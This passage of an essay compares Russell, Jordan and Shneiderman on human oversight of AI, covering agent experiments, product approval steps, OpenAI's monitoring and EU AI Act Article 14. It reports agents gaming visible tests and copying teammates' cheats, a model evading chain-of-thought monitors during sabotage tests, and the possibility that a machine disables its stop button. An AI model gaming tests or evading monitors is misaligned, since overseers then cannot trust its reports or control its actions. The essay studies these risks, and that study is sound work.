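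*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from each other, using six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

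A machine built the way Russell proposes would treat a rejection as strong evidence that people didn't want the cheat. Yet in experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated.

Vaid's findings also support Jordan's view that researchers should study whole systems. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The model was only part of the cause, because the agents also shared a record of each other's work, and the rule for accepting work rewarded anything that passed the visible tests. An engineer could change both without retraining, for example by removing rejected cheats from the record before other agents see them.

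### Human checks in products

Companies combine autonomy with approval, as OpenAI does in its newest products. In September 2026, it introduced "dots", which it describes as always-on agents built to handle everything. A dot can buy things with a card its user has stored, but purchases involve an approval step. OpenAI warns that approval alone doesn't confirm an order, so the user should check for the merchant's confirmation.

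This sensibly puts the person's decision at the point where a mistake costs money, but by then the agent may have chosen the shop and the product and discarded the alternatives. Someone approving a purchase sees only as much of the search as the agent presents, unlike the user of Shneiderman's camera, who sees the picture before pressing the button.

OpenAI has also built something like Shneiderman's control centers. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes automatic monitoring of every internal use in which the model operates other software. The system alerts people who can stop the work, and the company has a parallel system for customers' use. Having software do the monitoring avoids Bainbridge's problem of people losing concentration, but people then depend on the software to alert them.

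In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the company's previous model. But Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. The drop in flags probably does reflect better behavior, since its results on other tests improved too, but a model that hid more of its misbehavior would also get fewer flags.

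The Gray Swan tracker fits another of Shneiderman's proposals, inspection by outsiders. Faisal notes that most safety data still come from the developers. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI companies, so it is less independent than an aviation regulator.

### Article 14 and its timetable

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include programs that screen job applicants, grade exams, or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match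 before anyone acts on it.

Much of Article 14 resembles what Shneiderman proposes. It also reflects Bainbridge's concerns, because it requires that overseers be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But awareness is a fairly weak remedy for someone who has approved thousands of correct results. The experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues collected suggest that giving a person the final say will lower accuracy when the machine makes better decisions than the person does. The stronger reason for requiring human oversight is that a rejected job applicant should be able to find somebody who had the power to decide differently.

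The article leaves out Russell's main idea. It requires a stop button but doesn't address whether the machine has a reason to disable it. This hardly matters for a program that scores loan applications, which can't disable its button, but it would matter for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

The original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. It proposed final deadlines of December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On either timetable, late 2026 is too early to judge whether the duty improves decisions.

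### What Russell has asked governments to do

In his recent advocacy, Russell has focused on whether governments should let companies build the most powerful systems at all. In October 2025, he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Russell described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures from companies whose own leaders think the technology could cause human extinction, rather than a ban in the usual sense.

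This is a change of emphasis since 2022, when Russell wanted researchers to agree first on designs for beneficial machines, so that policymakers would have something concrete to require. The 2025 statement puts the burden of proof on developers without requiring assistance games or any other design. This approach makes sense if developers are building very capable agents faster than anyone is rebuilding AI along Russell's lines. It also brings him closer in practice to people who never wanted such machines. He would lift the ban if developers could show that the machines were safe, though, while people who object to superintelligence itself would still oppose it.

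### How the forecasts turned out

Each side's case rested partly on expectations about what AI would be able to do, and several of these now look wrong.

Jordan wrote in 2018 that human-imitative AI was still very far off. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof came via Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions it only in passing. In software, agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

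None of this proves that the models think as people do, and Jordan would deny that they do. But he also used the remoteness of human-level AI as a reason to work on something else, and that reason is now far weaker. His comparison with the artificial chemist is weakened most, because people can now realistically ask a machine to help design the factory. His arguments about provenance and incentives don't depend on how far away human-level AI is. A machine that can prove theorems still needs information about which scanner produced an image, and hospitals still need a reason to share their records.

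In 2022, Russell expected that over the next decade researchers would turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task from data. He thought they would return to systems built on logic and probability, made of separate parts with clear meanings, and would use deep learning mainly to connect these parts to raw data such as images. His reasons included that deep learning needed far more examples than people do and often failed in unfamiliar situations. He also thought deep learning might cause prominent projects such as self-driving cars to fail.

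Russell's decade lasts until 2032, so his forecast could still come true, but the field has mostly gone the other way. The Lean proof is a partial exception because it combines a neural network with formal logic, but the roles are nearly the reverse of what he described: the network finds the argument and the logical system checks it. He was right about some applications. He thought search engines might soon answer questions directly, and capable personal assistants might follow, if language understanding improved as quickly as image recognition had.

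This forecast matters to Russell's reform because in a system made of separate parts with clear meanings, an engineer could install and inspect a component that holds probabilities for what people want, whereas a large neural network has no obvious place for one. Russell's argument that fixed objectives are dangerous doesn't depend on how researchers build AI, but his hope of proving that a machine is beneficial was easier to believe when he expected machines to have parts that people could understand.

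Shneiderman treated people as the creative force behind any technology. In 2021, he denied that machines working by themselves could replace people or surpass them in intelligence, creativity or responsibility. He argued that machines lack curiosity and common sense, and that machine learning repeats the past. His example was Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from people's searches until their search habits changed and the predictions failed.

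Finding unknown security flaws and proving a famous conjecture are both hard to describe as repeating the past. Shneiderman could reply that Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, that other mathematicians developed the field around it, and that only people care about the answer. Those points are true, but they support only the smaller claim that people decide which problems are worth solving. They don't justify choosing tools over agents on the grounds that machines can't come up with anything new.

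Responsibility, by contrast, never depended on what machines can do, so Shneiderman's case for records, reversible actions and outside inspection holds even if his forecast was wrong. Agents that can do a day's work alone also give people more to inspect.
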